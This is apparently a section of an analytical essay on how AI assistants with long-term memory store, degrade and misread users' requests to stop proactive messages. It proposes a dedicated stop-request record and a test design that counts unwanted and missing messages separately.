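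A company can simply list what its assistant has learned, as emaqi, a much smaller product, does. *Managing chat history and settings* describes settings where a user sees the preferences that the assistant picked up from her conversations and can delete any of them. She can't add one by hand, but she can tell the assistant about it in the chat. She can also choose whether messages appear "Often", "Sometimes" or "Rarely", but not "Never", so someone who wants no messages has to find another way to say so. Emaqi's assistant only recommends titles, and its list is presumably short. A dot that reads email and calendars would store far more, and few people would go through hundreds of entries, though they might well read a page that listed only what they had asked the dot to stop.

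### How "not now" becomes "dislikes shopping tips"

An assistant that remembers people across weeks can't reread every conversation before each message, so it saves short notes. Suppose Mara replies "not now" to the headphones text and the assistant writes down "dislikes shopping tips". The note leaves out that she was talking about one evening and one pair of headphones. The earlier estimate put the chance that she wanted no tips at all at 46% after one "not now", but any system that reads the note later will treat that as certain.

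This would do little harm if it affected only shopping tips, because Mara would lose only some discounts. It becomes a problem when other parts of the assistant use the note. Sood (2026), in *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade*, describes an example in which a user asks ChatGPT to watch a product and gets a text when the price drops. If Mara asks for that in November, an old note about shopping tips could lead the assistant to withhold the alert she requested. It might also fail to tell her about a $300 refund on her television, since that could be mistaken for a shopping tip.

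The note is also hard to correct, because an assistant that treats the answer as settled sends nothing and so gets no feedback. If the note had recorded the assistant's uncertainty, the assistant might have mentioned the headphones once in the morning briefing and learned from her response.

A model can just as easily make the opposite mistake and treat a lasting request as temporary. GAIA's prompts separate lasting facts from temporary states that expire, which is useful for stop requests. "Not now" should be stored as a temporary state and "stop messaging me" as a lasting fact, but the model has to sort them correctly. If it records Mara's "stop messaging me" as "Mara is busy this evening", her request expires overnight and the tips return in the morning.

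Several of the agents in *A Life of Its Own* also rework their notes while the user is away, and some of these processes could damage a correctly saved stop request. The paper describes the processes below, but their likely effect on Mara's request is an inference.

- Sentient merges duplicate records and resolves contradictions when the user is idle. "Stop messaging me" on Monday and "remind me to ring the dentist" on Wednesday might look like a contradiction, and keeping only the newer one would bring the tips back.
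- Ombre-Brain, a memory component, lets memories fade unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled. A polite "no more tips, please" could fade sooner than a furious one, unless the agent had marked it as protected.
- The companion pulse, which is unrelated to OpenAI's product, prompts the model to revise its journal entries about itself, the user and their relationship if they haven't changed for 30 days. That may be good for a diary. But if Mara's refusal is in one of those entries, the model gets a monthly invitation to reconsider it.
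- OpenClaw has an optional job that turns recent notes into lasting memories without notifying the user, so she wouldn't know that its wording had changed.

Some of the projects contain partial remedies. GAIA's prompts tell the model to treat the user's own statements as evidence about her, but not the assistant's claims, so that its guesses aren't later taken as facts. Under that rule, Mara's "not now" would count as evidence, but the assistant's claim that she "dislikes shopping tips" would not. N.E.K.O's summaries keep a history of the user's corrections, which should make corrected mistakes less likely to return.

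### A record that keeps the doubt

An assistant could avoid most of these errors by storing each stop request in its own record, separate from general notes about the user. The record would contain the user's exact words, the message she was answering, and the assistant's interpretation of her reply. The table shows such a record for each of Mara's two replies, using the estimates and decisions from earlier sections.

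| Entry | "Stop messaging me" | "Not now" |
|---|---|---|
| What she was answering | A text about cheaper headphones, 9:40 pm | The same text |
| What stops | Shopping tips and the briefing, on every channel | Shopping tips, on every channel |
| What continues | Medicine reminders, and replies when she writes | The briefing, medicine reminders and replies |
| What ends it | Mara asks for them again | Morning, when the briefing may mention the headphones once |
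| How sure the assistant is | 97% that it covers the next shopping text, 60% for the briefing, 37% for the reminder | Almost certain for tonight, 46% that she wants no tips at all |
| What it told her | What has stopped, what continues, and how to change it | "OK, nothing more about shopping tonight" |
| Her corrections | None yet | None yet |

The user's exact words are the most important thing to save, because the assistant can reinterpret them later. If Mara complains for a third time that week, it can reread all three complaints together, which it couldn't do if it had saved only a summary such as "dislikes shopping tips".

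The time of each reply matters because an assistant that stored only the number of refusals couldn't tell three at various hours from three at about 9:40 pm. It might stop the tips altogether when the user only wanted her evenings free.

Only the software needs the percentages. Mara would see something like "On Monday you wrote 'stop messaging me'. I've stopped shopping tips and your morning briefing. Medicine reminders are still on." Each item could have a switch beside it. This is more useful than a list of everything the assistant has inferred about her, because it answers the question she is most likely to have.

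A few rules would keep the record from degrading as ordinary notes do. Code should check it before every unprompted message, including messages on channels that didn't exist when Mara wrote. Background maintenance shouldn't change it. The model may propose a new reading when Mara says something new, but it shouldn't change the reading just because a month has passed. If she corrects the record, her correction should override both the original reading and anything the assistant later infers from old chats. Otherwise the assistant could misread the same two words again.

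With this design, private information may stay on file for years, because people sometimes explain themselves when they ask for quiet, as in "stop, I'm at the hospital with my mother." The assistant could keep the instruction and drop the explanation, but the explanation is also the best clue to how long the user wants quiet. Once the request has a definite end, the assistant can delete the rest of the message. For a request with no end, a short quotation of the instruction itself is probably enough.

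The percentages may also give a false impression of accuracy. A model that puts 60% on the briefing may have little reason to choose 60% over 50%. Three labels (sure, fairly sure, guessing) would work nearly as well for most decisions. Any label is better than none, because without one the next process to read the record has no sign that the assistant was guessing.

### How to tell whether a request held

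OpenAI presents dots as able to understand what users mean. The first heading in its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) is "A model built to understand what you mean". Its December announcement described dots as better at following instructions, remembering how users like to work, and knowing when to check in, but gave no figures for any of these. Someone who has told a dot to stop messaging them would want to know how often dots misread such requests, and whether they then send too many messages or too few.

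The open-source study doesn't give that number either, because nobody ran the code. It shows that Leon could misread "maybe later", but not how often it does.

In Meta's process, Alignerr's freelancers simulated conversations with chatbots and judged whether the chatbots' proactive messages were relevant, friendly and within the rules. Reviewers who work this way can catch a message that shouldn't have been sent, but they can't easily notice a missing reminder, because they only rate messages that were sent.

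A fair test would use an assistant like Mara's, which sends several kinds of message, and specify in advance which ones the user wants to stop. The user would then write "stop messaging me", "not now" or "stop these". The test should run for several simulated weeks with memory maintenance switched on, because an assistant that complies on the first evening may lose the request when its memory is later cleaned up. During this time, the user should also make a few specific requests, such as a reminder to ring the dentist, to check whether the assistant starts sending the tips again.

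The testers would have to count unwanted messages and missing ones separately, because an assistant that never wrote again would have a perfect score on unwanted messages even though Mara would have missed every dose. They could also ask the assistant at the end, "What have you stopped sending me?", and compare its answer with its log. A wrong answer would matter even if the assistant had sent every message correctly, because asking that question is the easiest way for Mara to find a mistake before it harms her.
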